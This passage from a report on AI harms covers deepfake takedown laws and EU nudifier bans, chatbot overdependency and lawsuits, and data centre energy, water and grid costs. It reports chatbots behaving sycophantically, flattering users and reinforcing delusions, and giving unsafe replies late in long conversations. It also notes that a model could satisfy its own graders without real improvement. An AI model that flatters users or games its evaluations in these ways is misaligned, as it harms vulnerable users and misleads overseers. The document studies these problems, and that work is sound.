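Experience with copyright suggests the worry is reasonable. In a 2016 study of millions of copyright complaints, Urban, Karaganis and Schofield found that nearly a third were of questionable validity. Most of those complaints came from automated systems, whereas a request under the Take It Down Act needs a signature and a statement that the person depicted did not consent.

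A 2024 experiment also suggests that platforms may not remove these images without a legal duty. Qiwei and colleagues at the University of Michigan posted 50 AI-generated nude images on X and reported half as copyright violations and half as non-consensual nudity. X removed all 25 images reported for copyright within about a day, but after three weeks it had removed none of the others. The images were equally explicit, so the most likely explanation is that copyright law gave X a reason to act that its own policy did not.

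A platform can restore a lawful photo it removed by mistake, but it cannot make people forget a sexual fake or delete the copies they have saved. That is a good reason to keep the removal deadline. Legislators could still reduce abuse of the complaints process by penalising knowingly false complaints and giving the person who posted the image a quick appeal.

### Bans on the tools

Removal deadlines apply to images that someone has already posted. ComplexDiscovery's *Three jurisdictions, two weeks* points out that the EU has intervened earlier, by banning the systems that make such images. The ban was not in the Commission's original proposal to amend the AI Act. Cuatrecasas reports that the Council, which represents the member states' governments, first added it in March 2026, and it took effect on 2 December.

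The ban applies to realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts or of the person engaged in sexually explicit activities, unless that person has given explicit consent. It also covers child sexual abuse material. According to the text published by the Future of Life Institute, a company may not offer an AI system in two situations:

- The system is intended to produce such material.
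- The system can foreseeably and repeatedly produce it without significant technical changes, and the company has no adequate safeguards to prevent this and correct misuse.

The second situation brings general chatbots under the ban. The recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) list possible safeguards, including cleaning data, training a model to refuse, filtering its output and responding to reports of abuse. Under the recitals, safeguards are judged by their results, so having a weak filter is not enough. Users break the ban only if they set out to make such material.

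However, the recitals exclude realistic pictures of partly naked people if no intimate parts are visible and there is no explicit sexual activity. Many of the bikini pictures CCDH counted would therefore probably be outside the ban. Other laws may apply to them, but a company could comply with this one while its model continued to produce humiliating pictures of people much like Grok's.

Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply*. On the ban's first day, the Commission asked Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing to keep nudifiers out of app stores, search results and social networks.

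That morning, Mantzarlis could still open nine of the ten most-visited nudifier sites in Germany and Italy. The ten had received 6.3 million visits from the EU in October. To avoid harming anyone, he tested them with an AI-generated picture of a person who does not exist. None rejected it, and six produced a nude image for free. Most relied on users ticking a box to confirm that they had consent. One day is too short to judge the ban, and the test could not prove a violation because the picture showed nobody real. Mantzarlis suggests that regulators could run proper tests with photos donated by volunteers.

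Some critics think the EU should have enforced its existing rules first. Vergnolle doubts that new provisions are the best way forward while the case against X is unresolved, and EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, calls the new bans rushed in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026). Criticism of the delay in the X case is fair. But the strictest duties in the Digital Services Act apply only to the largest platforms, and most nudifier sites are small and often based abroad, so enforcing the Act more vigorously would help against X but do little about those sites.

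Minnesota has passed its own ban, and xAI has sued to block it. Masnick has no sympathy for Grok or nudifiers, but he thinks the law is so broad that it probably violates the constitutional right to free speech. If the courts agree, American states will have to define the prohibited tools more narrowly.

### What the person in the picture can expect

Suppose a woman posts a holiday photo and a stranger tries to use AI to make a nude image of her from it. Filtered training data, a refusal by the model, an output check or a ban that closes the website can each prevent the image from being made. She doesn't have to do anything, and may never know that someone tried. Image matching, removal and prosecution start only once the image exists, although matching can block the next upload and the threat of prosecution may deter some people.

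The later measures also depend largely on her. She has to find the picture, report it to every site that hosts it, and perhaps look at it again each time. Even if each site removes the picture within a 48-hour deadline, her colleagues may already have seen it, and anyone may have saved it. If the stranger made it with a private app and never shared it, there is no posted copy for her to report.

Public figures face the same problem on many sites at once. Shultz and colleagues searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and found 50 members linked to sexual deepfakes. Of these, 46 were women, or about one in six of the Parliament's women. For most, the link was a page advertising a nudifier beside their portrait or a leftover search result, but eight women appeared in manipulated sexual images that were still online. The researchers want regulators to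 act without waiting for victims to complain, and to judge success by how much abuse they prevent rather than how many images platforms remove.

The early measure that would most help a woman depends on which service a stranger uses to make sexual images of her. On X, one company controlled both the model and the account that posted its pictures, so a strict rule on editing photos and a check before posting could have protected her with little downside. A nudifier site makes its money from undressing people in photos, so it has no reason to add either measure. Regulators have a better chance of protecting her through the companies the site needs, such as app stores, search engines, payment services and web hosts.

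## What protects people who come to depend on a chatbot?

Domínguez Hernández and colleagues use the term overdependency for the harm to people who come to depend on a chatbot. These people return willingly and may get real comfort from it, so it is harder to say what a company should prevent than it is with sexual deepfakes, which can harm people who have never used AI. Few of the papers Domínguez Hernández and colleagues reviewed covered overdependency, but many people now turn to AI for company, conversation or emotional support. In a representative sample of 2,028 British adults, 33% had done so during the previous year, and 4% did so daily, according to *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025). Most of those who had used AI this way chose a general-purpose chatbot such as ChatGPT rather than a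 companion app.

Overdependency covers at least three problems. Some users become emotionally reliant on a chatbot and withdraw from other people. Others develop delusions that the chatbot reinforces. In the most serious reported cases, users in despair harmed themselves after long conversations with a chatbot.

### Documented cases and allegations

In early 2025 Eugene Torres, an accountant, began using a chatbot for office work and came to believe that he was trapped in a false universe. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) cites almost 300 cases of such "delusional spiraling" collected by the Human Line Project, a support group. It also cites reports linking serious cases to at least 14 deaths. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) uses the chat logs of 19 people who said a chatbot had harmed them psychologically.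 Journalists had already confirmed some of the events in the logs.

The logs are good evidence of what the chatbots wrote. But people shared them because something had gone wrong, so the logs cannot establish how common such spirals are or whether the same people would have become ill without the chatbots.

Most claims about chatbots and self-harm come from lawsuits. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025, and his parents accuse ChatGPT of coaching him. They also say that OpenAI uses technology to block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025)). OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. It says the chatbot directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he told it his suicidal thoughts began years before he first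 used it (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025)). These accounts don't fully contradict each other, because a chatbot can recommend a helpline many times and still give dangerous answers in between.

### What larger studies have found

The largest experiment, by Kirk and colleagues, had 3,534 participants. The 2,028 adults in the main group talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, and the other 1,506 talked to it once. The researchers adjusted the internal activations of an open model, Llama-3.1-70B, to produce five versions, from one that was cold and formal to one that was warm and acted eager for a relationship.

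Compared with people who used the cold versions, those who used the warm ones felt 6 points sadder on a 100-point scale when conversations ended, and 10 points more understood. They found the warm versions 11 points more engaging in the first session, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. After a month, warmth had no detectable effect on emotional health. The estimate was zero, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations, so any average effect over that period must be tiny.

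About 23% of the participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less, which the researchers treat as an early sign of dependence. They estimate that one more person shows this pattern for every 23 who get a warm version instead of a cold one, or for every 11 when the warm version also discusses personal matters instead of politics. The pattern is based on participants' ratings, not a medical diagnosis.

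Heavy users do worse in other studies, but it is hard to tell why. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) followed 981 people who were asked to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Participants' average use ranged from one minute a day to almost 28. Those who spent longer on it were lonelier at the end, socialised less and depended on it more. The regression coefficients were small, at 0.03 for loneliness (on a four-point scale) and 0.10 for dependence (on a five-point scale). The researchers chose the topic and whether people typed or spoke, but participants decided how long to talk, so loneliness may have led to heavy use instead of resulting from it. The study also had no comparison group without a chatbot.

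Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, an app where people talk to invented characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about 12 months later. People who used the app more intensively at the start tended to keep doing so, and sustained use was associated with slightly lower well-being, mainly because these users spent less time with others in person. Through this chain, a user whose initial intensity was one standard deviation above average had an expected well-being 0.03 standard deviations lower. The second survey measured chatbot use, time with people and well-being at the same time, so it can't show which changed first.

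Some people do seem to benefit from chatbots. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) cites experiments in which AI companions temporarily reduced loneliness, especially when users felt heard. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), a randomised trial of a chatbot designed to improve well-being, found preliminary evidence that it did, but can't rule out that any engaging activity would have helped. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises another trial, in which 183 people were given either a companion chatbot or word games for 21 days. The chatbot had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships, and the word games were more habit-forming.

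Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, asked people whether they would rather discuss an emotional experience with a human or an AI, then randomly assigned them to one. Only those who had chosen the AI rated its support as better than a human's. But talking to the AI made people more willing to choose it next time, even if they had originally asked for a human. In the 28-day ChatGPT trial, daily conversations on personal topics also shifted people's preferences towards AI and away from other people.

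None of these studies could provide much evidence about rare crises. OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of its weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. At that rate, we would expect fewer than one such person in a trial of 981 people. A trial could therefore find an average effect close to zero even if chatbots severely harmed a small share of a very large number of users.

### How user approval teaches a model to agree

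A sycophantic model agrees with its users and flatters them too readily. Developers can cause this unintentionally, because post-training rewards answers that people prefer, and people usually judge an answer straight after reading it.

In one experiment in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a model that was either sycophantic or not. Those who used the sycophantic model rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale and half a point less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the model's answers more highly and said they were more likely to use it again, by half a point. A developer that trained a model to increase either answer ratings or people's stated intention to return would be rewarding sycophancy.

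In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o praise almost anything users wrote, and withdrew it within days. The company later explained that it had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training, which weakened the training signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

A calculation shows how agreement can strengthen a delusion. Suppose a woman thinks there is a 10% chance that she has discovered a new law of physics. She asks five physicists separately, and each is three times as likely to agree with her if she is right as if she is wrong. If all five agree, her estimate should rise to about 96%. A chatbot that agrees with everybody provides no evidence, so after five encouraging replies her estimate should still be 10%. If she gives its replies the same weight as the physicists', her estimate will rise to 96% anyway, even though she is probably wrong.

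*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling* models a perfectly rational user, who can still spiral into delusion. Restricting the chatbot to true statements does not solve the problem, because it can still choose truths that support the user's belief. Telling the user that the chatbot may be sycophantic is not enough either.

Developers could collect ratings after weeks of use instead of relying on first impressions. Kirk and colleagues found that these impressions overstate how much people will like a warm model later, and that people came to like the colder versions more over time. A company that trained on later ratings would have less reason to make its model ingratiating, though it might lose some new users to a competitor with a friendlier model.

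### Why safeguards weaken in long conversations

On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* that its safeguards were less reliable in long conversations than in short ones. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a helpline when a user first mentioned suicide, then give an unsafe answer many messages later.

A model writes each reply as a continuation of the conversation. If it has spent hundreds of messages playing a devoted partner or praising a theory, another reply in the same style becomes likely. Safety training on short exchanges probably has less influence by then. A request can also seem harmless unless the model connects it with something the user wrote much earlier or in a separate conversation.

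OpenAI has since trained its models on long conversations and added "safety summaries", short notes about earlier signs of danger that it keeps for a limited time. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that safe responses improved by 50% in long test conversations about suicide and self-harm. When the signs were spread over several conversations, the improvement was 39% for GPT-5.5 Instant, then the default model. OpenAI did not publish the rates behind these percentages. A 50% improvement could mean that safe responses rose from 40% to 60%, which would leave 40% of responses unsafe, or from 60% to 90%, which would leave 10% unsafe.

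Long conversations were still a problem for the industry in August 2026. *DelusionEval* (2026) tested how newer models would respond in 677 conversation histories from 18 people who had reported delusional spirals. The models continued to show behaviours characteristic of such spirals.

### OpenAI's figures and who graded them

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) gives the most detailed figures on any company's safeguards. The company had trained GPT-5 on conversations about distress, with advice from more than 170 clinicians. It had also expanded access to crisis helplines, sent sensitive conversations to safer models and added reminders to take breaks. The table shows its estimates of how many users were affected and how much the model improved.

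| | Psychosis or mania | Suicide and self-harm | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly users with possible signs | 0.07% | 0.15% (explicit signs of planning or intent) | 0.15% |
| Fall in undesired replies in real use, compared with GPT-5 in August | 65% | 65% | about 80% |
| Fall in undesired replies on hard cases according to clinicians, compared with GPT-4o | 39% | 52% | 42% |
| Acceptable replies in automated tests, August version → October version | 27% → 92% | 77% → 91% | 50% → 97% |

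ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.15% was about 1.2 million people. Some users appear in more than one column.

The clinicians found a much smaller improvement than the automated test did. In the automated test on psychosis and mania, undesired replies fell from 73% to 8%, a drop of almost 90%, whereas the clinicians saw a drop of 39%. The clinicians compared the new model with an older one than the automated test used, which should if anything have made the improvement look larger. The comparison is not strict, because the conversations differed. Still, OpenAI trained the model to follow its own written guidelines and used those same guidelines for the automated scores, so a model could learn to satisfy them without improving as much in a psychiatrist's judgment.

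The clinicians came from a network OpenAI had assembled, and they agreed only 71% to 77% of the time on whether a reply was acceptable. The choice of test also affects the result. On a separate benchmark in OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, covering users' intent to harm themselves, the score rose only from 87% to 93%.

None of the figures measure whether users were better off afterwards. OpenAI did report the disagreement among clinicians and warned that its estimates could change, which is more than most of its competitors have disclosed. But it chose the categories, the conversations and the definition of a good reply. Outside researchers could run a better test if they could read anonymised conversations and ask consenting users, some weeks later, how they were sleeping and whether they were seeing friends.

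### Detecting a crisis

Because crises are rare, even a good detector raises many false alarms. Suppose 1,500 of a million users show signs of suicidal intent. A detector that finds 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else will flag 1,350 of these users and 9,985 others, so only about one alert in eight is correct.

Showing all these people a helpline number does little harm, but calling the police to their homes without a human check would be reckless. OpenAI takes an intermediate approach for teenagers whose accounts are linked to a parent's. Staff review the alert and contact the parent if they see signs of acute distress. This may save a life, but a stranger reads the teenager's messages, and some teenagers will stop being honest with the chatbot if they know that.

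### Limits on companion behaviour

A company can also make its chatbot less like a companion. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, attachment was strongest with a moderately warm version, and the typical model released in 2025 was fairly close to that level of warmth. Making a chatbot colder has a drawback, though. Of the people who said goodbye to the coldest version at the end of the study, 15.8% felt worse afterwards, compared with 2% to 3.5% for the other versions.

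People who already depend on a chatbot may also suffer when it changes. *CoMPASS* (2026), a benchmark for behaviour that encourages dependence, cites research on users who grieved when a company replaced their model. After OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, complaints led it to restore the model for paying customers within days. A company should therefore warn users before making a popular chatbot more distant.

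CoMPASS tests how a chatbot responds to a user who has cut off human contact and become almost completely dependent on it, which is a narrower aim than reducing warmth. Encouraging this isolation and dependence would be wrong even if AI companionship is good for many other people, so developers can act on this behaviour before researchers settle the wider question.

### Estimating age

Companies can apply stricter limits to children if they know which users are children. Character.AI stopped under-18s from holding open-ended conversations with its characters in November 2025. In January 2026 OpenAI began estimating users' ages from signals such as what time of day they are active and how long they have had an account. ChatGPT applies stricter settings to anyone it estimates to be under 18. Adults wrongly estimated to be under 18 can prove their age to an outside company with a selfie.

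This spares most adults from showing identification, but it requires OpenAI to analyse everyone's behaviour. Identity documents can also be stolen once they are collected. In October 2025 the chat service Discord disclosed that attackers might have obtained about 70,000 users' identity photos, many of them submitted to appeal age decisions. Under a law California passed that year, operating systems on phones and computers will send apps only the user's age bracket. That reveals much less, but it relies on someone entering the right age when setting up the device.

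### Laws and regulators

California's companion chatbot law, Senate Bill 243, took effect on 1 January 2026. An operator must tell users that they are talking to AI if a reasonable person could think otherwise. It must also publish and follow a procedure for responding to users' suicidal thoughts, including referring them to a crisis service. When the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must take reasonable steps to prevent sexually explicit images and remind the user at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot is not human. People harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 for each one.

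From July 2027, operators must also report each year how many crisis referrals they made. Referrals are easy to count, but their number is a weak measure of safety. OpenAI says ChatGPT directed Adam Raine to seek help more than 100 times before he died by suicide.

New York has required similar reminders and a crisis procedure since November 2025. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) points out that people can respond to a chatbot as though it had a human mind even when they know it is software, so reminders probably have a limited effect. Illinois went further in August 2025 and banned companies from offering therapy by AI.

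Regulators elsewhere have focused on children. Italy's privacy authority fined the maker of the companion app Replika €5 million in 2025, partly because it did not check users' ages. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies in September 2025, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI, to explain how they test companion chatbots and limit their effects on children. The order did not accuse the companies of breaking the law.

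### The lawsuits

In February 2026 a California court placed twelve lawsuits against OpenAI, including Raine v. OpenAI, under joint management in an order titled *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). The plaintiffs argue that ChatGPT is an unreasonably dangerous product that reinforced delusions and endorsed suicidal thoughts, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). To win, they have to show that a defect in the product contributed to the harm, which is difficult when a person was already ill. None of the cases appears to have reached a verdict.

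In October the legal group Tech Justice Law (2026) announced further suits, including one over the death of a 15-year-old. In April a judge refused to dismiss or pause a separate federal case about a man who killed his mother and then himself, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle several families' lawsuits, including one over the suicide of a 14-year-old in Florida. Settlements can compensate families, but they leave open whether the law treats a chatbot's design as defective.

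State governments are using a different argument. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, following Florida in June (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). They mainly claim that the company told the public, and parents in particular, that its products were safe when they were not. They cite sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI tried to build dependency. They also accuse it of collecting children's data without proper consent and of doing too little to identify child users, although identifying them may require collecting more data.

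Proving that OpenAI made misleading statements may be easier than proving that ChatGPT caused a particular death, because the first depends largely on what OpenAI said and what it knew at the time. If the states win, a company that publishes a flattering safety figure while its staff have seen worse results could have to defend that figure in court.

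## What can be done about electricity, water and the treatment of data workers?

Developers can reduce many of the harms described so far by changing how a model responds, but this does not address the harms of producing and running it. Even a chatbot that never misleads anyone needs electricity, much of it from gas or coal, and developers train it on examples that people sorted by hand, sometimes for less than $2 an hour. The 2024 typology places environmental damage mainly at the biospheric level, but some of the harm affects particular people, such as those who live beside a data centre and share its power grid and water supply.

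### How much electricity and water data centres use

Data centres used 485 terawatt-hours (485 billion kilowatt-hours) of electricity in 2025, 17% more than the year before, according to *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* by the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body. The IEA estimates that this was about 1.5% of world electricity demand. The total covers all data centres, including those that store email and stream films. Electricity use in centres built mainly for AI rose by 50% in the same year.

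The IEA's central projection is that data centres will use 950 TWh of electricity in 2030, about 3% of world demand. Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026) reports that the agency's November forecast was slightly higher, at roughly 1,000 TWh under governments' stated policies. Carbon dioxide emissions from data centres would rise by 70% by 2030, according to Kitson's *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030* (2026). But even in 2035, the IEA expects data centres to produce only about 2% of emissions from electricity generation.

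These global shares don't show how concentrated the demand is. A large AI data centre can draw more than 100 megawatts, as much as 100,000 households, and the IEA estimates that the largest one under construction could use as much electricity as two million households. A national grid may meet this demand easily even when the local grid needs new power lines and plants.

Data centres consume most of their water indirectly, through the power plants that supply their electricity. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated in 2024 that American data centres consumed about 66 billion litres on site in 2023, mostly for cooling, while those power plants consumed about 800 billion litres to supply them. A company that reports only its cooling water can therefore leave out most of the total.

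### What a figure for one request includes

*Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed company figures. They found that the median text prompt to Google's Gemini app in May 2025 used 0.24 watt-hours (Wh), less than a television uses in nine seconds. The AI chips used 0.14 Wh and other processors and memory used 0.06 Wh. Idle backup machines and building overhead, such as cooling, added about 0.02 Wh each.

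Microsoft's researchers calculated a similar figure, rather than measuring it, from the speed of large open models and the power drawn by the computers running them (Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues, 2025, *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling*). The table compares these results with figures from two other companies.

| Figure | Electricity | Water | What it includes |
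|---|---|---|---|
| Google, median text prompt | 0.24 Wh | 0.26 mL | Chips, supporting computers, idle machines, building overhead and cooling water. Leaves out training, external networks and users' devices |
| OpenAI, average ChatGPT query | 0.34 Wh | 0.3 mL | OpenAI did not explain |
| Microsoft, median ordinary query | 0.31 Wh | Not given | Chips, supporting computers and building overhead. Leaves out training |
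| Microsoft, median long query, as in reasoning | 3.91 Wh | Not given | The same |
| Mistral, answer of 400 tokens | Not given | 45 mL | A lifecycle assessment, which normally also counts water used to generate electricity and make hardware |

Mistral's water figure is about 170 times Google's, but the companies measured different things, so the gap does not show that Mistral wastes more water. Google's carbon figure of 0.03 grams per prompt also depends on the choice of method, because the company takes credit for the clean energy it buys. Without that credit, Google's emissions per kilowatt-hour in 2024 would have been 3.7 times as high.

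Google's published figure is also a median, so multiplying it by the number of prompts does not give total electricity use. Google's researchers calculated the average energy per prompt for each model behind the app, ranked the models by that average, and reported the average for the model that handled the middle prompt. The small share of prompts that go to models using much more energy can therefore use a lot of electricity without affecting the published figure. Elsworth and colleagues chose the median because it better represents a typical user, which is reasonable. Oviedo and colleagues estimate that a billion ordinary queries would take 0.7 gigawatt-hours, or 0.7 Wh each. That is more than twice their own median, because the total includes unusually long answers, networks and spare machines.

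Garland and Heneghan (2026), in *Typical-query energy figures mislead institutional AI electricity demand*, modelled AI electricity use at an Australian university. If the university multiplied a typical per-prompt figure by the number of prompts its staff and students typed, it would miss about 70% of the electricity its AI requests used, and up to 93% by 2030 if it came to rely heavily on AI. The most demanding tenth of requests account for around 60% of the energy, and one visible prompt can set off many hidden requests when an AI agent handles it. For a university with 20,000 students, they estimate current use at 17.3 megawatt-hours (MWh) a year, less than two average American homes use. By 2030 it could be 287 MWh, though their estimates for that year range from 42 to 831.

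Agents use more energy partly because they reread so much. A request from a coding agent may include 68,000 tokens of code and earlier steps, compared with about 1,000 for a chat request. *The SIMPLE Law for Energy Cost of LLM Inference* (2026) estimates that, in a small model, the agent's request takes 13 times as much energy as the chat request, or 4.8 times if the system reuses earlier calculations.

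### How total use can rise while each request gets cheaper

Suppose a chatbot answers one billion requests a day at 0.3 Wh each, which comes to 300 MWh. Engineers then halve the energy per request to 0.15 Wh, and the number of requests triples:

3 billion × 0.15 Wh = 450 MWh

If each request becomes twice as efficient but the number of requests triples, total use still rises by 50%. With that efficiency gain, total use rises whenever requests more than double.

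The mix of requests can affect energy use more than their number. If a tenth of the three billion requests come from coding agents, and each of those uses 13 times as much energy as any other request, the total is 990 MWh. Reusing earlier calculations would cut that to about 620 MWh.

Something similar has happened in practice, with much larger changes. The IEA reports that the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold each year, yet electricity use in AI data centres grew by half in 2025. Some of that growth came from training, but the IEA also points to video generation, reasoning and agents, which can use hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text answer.

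Efficiency still saved electricity in the example, because three billion requests would have taken 900 MWh without it. The saving is smaller if people sent more requests because each one had become cheaper, which economists call the rebound effect.

### Smaller models, better chips and the choice of site

A deployer can save electricity immediately by sending simple requests to a smaller model. Oviedo and colleagues estimate that a median query takes 0.06 Wh in one mid-sized open model and 0.39 Wh in a much larger one. They expect better models, software and chips to reduce energy per query by a factor of 8 to 20. In one of their scenarios, long queries raise daily use from 0.7 to 1.7 gigawatt-hours, and these improvements lower it to 0.8. However, the calculation assumes that the number of queries stays at a billion a day, which is the assumption most likely to fail as AI use grows.

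Companies can also choose where and when to compute. A training run can pause when electricity is scarce and resume when wind or solar power is plentiful, but users' requests need to be answered right away. The IEA suggests offering data centres a faster grid connection if they agree to cut their demand at busy times. On-site batteries would make those cuts easier.

Choosing one site over another can reduce carbon emissions but use up scarce water, or the reverse. Evaporating water is an efficient way to cool computers, so a company that switches to air cooling in a dry region may need more electricity. Google says its new data centres will normally use air cooling where water stress is highest. That seems the right choice, since electricity is easier to bring from far away than water.

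Some developers avoid the wait for a grid connection by burning gas on site. The IEA expects data centres to have 15 to 27 gigawatts of this on-site capacity by 2030, mostly in the United States. This may protect other customers from paying for new power lines, but it moves the air pollution closer to the neighbours.

### What companies have to disclose

Since 2024 the European Union has required operators of all but the smallest data centres to report their electricity and water use each year. The public sees only combined figures, so residents cannot look up a nearby data centre. The AI Act also requires developers to record how much energy their general-purpose models consume, but they give this information to regulators on request and do not have to publish it.

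Disclosure would help grid planners, who now have to guess how much power a proposed data centre will use, and help customers choose between suppliers, though it saves no electricity by itself. Garland and Heneghan want providers to publish figures for each kind of task and institutions to ask for them when they buy AI services. A university could go further and require a yearly total for its own account, which would be more useful than another median figure and should include the hidden requests that agents make.

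### Who pays for new power lines and plants

A utility that expects a large data centre may have to build power lines, and somebody may have to build a power plant. If the data centre then uses less electricity than planned, or never opens, other customers may have to cover the cost. But if the grid has spare capacity, a big new customer can lower everyone's rates by sharing the existing costs.

In modelling by consultants at the Brattle Group, the same large data centre either cut other customers' electricity rates by about 6% or raised them by about 9% (Roberts, 2026, *The truth about data centers and electricity prices*). The result depended mostly on spare capacity, whether the data centre's promised demand materialised, and the rules about what the data centre had to pay.

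Regulators can change those rules through a large-load tariff, which sets special terms for customers that need a lot of power. E3's *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (2026) counts at least 38 new ones in the United States since 2018, 30 of them from 2025 and 2026. Martucci's *Large-load tariffs increasingly rely on upfront payments, exit fees, ramp schedules* (2026) reports that these tariffs increasingly include upfront payments and exit fees.

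Ohio's largest utility, AEP Ohio, introduced one of the strictest tariffs in 2025. Under a 12-year contract, a data centre must pay for at least 85% of the capacity it reserves. If it reserves 100 megawatts and uses 40, it still pays for 85. Before the tariff, 50 customers had asked for a total of 30 gigawatts. Requests then fell to 5.6 gigawatts, according to E&E News' *Has Ohio found a way to predict the power needs of data centers?*

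The fall shows that the tariff discouraged speculative requests, but it does not show that anyone's bill went down. The Marietta Times' *AEP Ohio says new data center tariff is working* (2026) reports that Ohio's manufacturers, themselves large buyers of electricity, argue that the utility never had good evidence for the 30 gigawatts. The Buckeye Institute's *Data Center Tariff Undermines Ohio's Competitive Edge* warns that the tariff's terms will drive data centres out of the state and leave households to pay for the grid expansion.

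Forecasts of higher electricity demand can raise bills even before demand rises. PJM, the grid operator for Ohio and much of the eastern United States, pays power plants in advance to be available, and it pays more when it expects higher demand. Its independent market monitor found that forecasts for data centres that did not yet exist had added $21.3 billion to these costs over three years, according to the Ohio Manufacturers' Association's *Inflated Ohio Utility Load Forecasts Drive Electric Prices Higher* (2026). E3, however, finds no quantitative evidence that other customers have subsidised data centres in the past. Both findings could be correct, because it is hard to predict the cost of a sudden boom from past rates.

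In September 2026 the US House of Representatives passed a bill to limit how far data centres can shift costs to other customers. Analysts at ClearView Energy Partners thought it would mainly reinforce what states were already doing, as Howland (2026) reports in *House passes ratepayer protection bill to limit data center cost shifts*. A well-designed tariff seems the best available protection for household bills, but it doesn't address noise, air pollution or water.

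### Local votes on construction

According to *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026), American voters favoured limits on data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures on 3 November 2026. The exception was in Harwood, North Dakota. Voters approved five complete bans, 12 partial bans and three six-month pauses. Nine of the 40 measures were non-binding, so those results expressed opposition without stopping a project.

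Grove City, Ohio, took a more flexible approach. Voters there must now approve any development that covers more than 50 acres, needs more than 20 megawatts, or uses more than 500,000 gallons of water a day. This gives residents some bargaining power, since a company that wants their votes has a reason to offer cleaner electricity or a cooling system that uses less water.

The people who gain from a data centre, mainly users of AI services and shareholders of the companies that sell them, mostly live elsewhere. The town may gain tax revenue and construction work, but some towns give up part of the tax to attract the project, and a finished data centre employs few people for its size. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, reports that data centres are more likely to be in communities of colour. He traces much of the current opposition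 to Memphis, where Black-led groups challenged the pollution from an xAI site.

A ban can protect one town, but it doesn't reduce the demand for computing, so the company may build in the next county, where residents may be poorer or less organised. State or national standards for air, noise and water would protect those people as well.

### Could AI save more energy than it uses?

Supporters of AI argue that it will cut emissions elsewhere, for instance by running factories and power grids more efficiently. The IEA estimates that well-documented uses could save 13 exajoules of energy a year by 2035, about 3% of the world's final consumption. It expects data centres to use 950 TWh in 2030, or about 3.4 exajoules, so the possible saving is several times larger.

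According to the IEA, the saving depends on companies and governments overcoming barriers such as missing data and a lack of digital skills. Faster economic growth from AI could also raise energy demand by 1% to 4% in 2035, which might cancel the saving. Monitoring an electrical transformer for faults does not require a chatbot, so savings of that kind do little to justify the electricity that chatbots consume.

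*AI adoption induces divergent net energy changes across economic sectors* (2026) gives a formula for the net effect in one part of the economy:

ΔE = αE[(1 − η)(1 + ε) − 1] + E_new

Here E is the energy the sector already uses, α is how widely it adopts AI, η is the share of energy saved per unit of output, and ε is the growth in output that the lower cost causes. E_new is additional demand. Suppose a sector uses 100 units of energy and adopts AI in half its work, saving 20% of the energy there. If output in that half grows by 10% and additional demand is 4 units, total use falls by 2 units. If output in that half grows by 30% instead, total use rises by 6 units.

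Whether AI saves energy depends on the sector. Better control of office heating probably does, because cheaper heating does not make companies want many more offices. But helping a lawyer review a contract in half the time does not reduce the heating the building needs. AI may plausibly cut emissions in particular uses, but this is a projection, while the electricity use of data centres can already be measured.

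### The people who label data and review disturbing content

Besides labelling examples and rating answers, some data workers read or watch disturbing material so that a developer can train a filter to recognise it. The developer usually hires an outsourcing company, which either employs the workers or treats them as self-employed.

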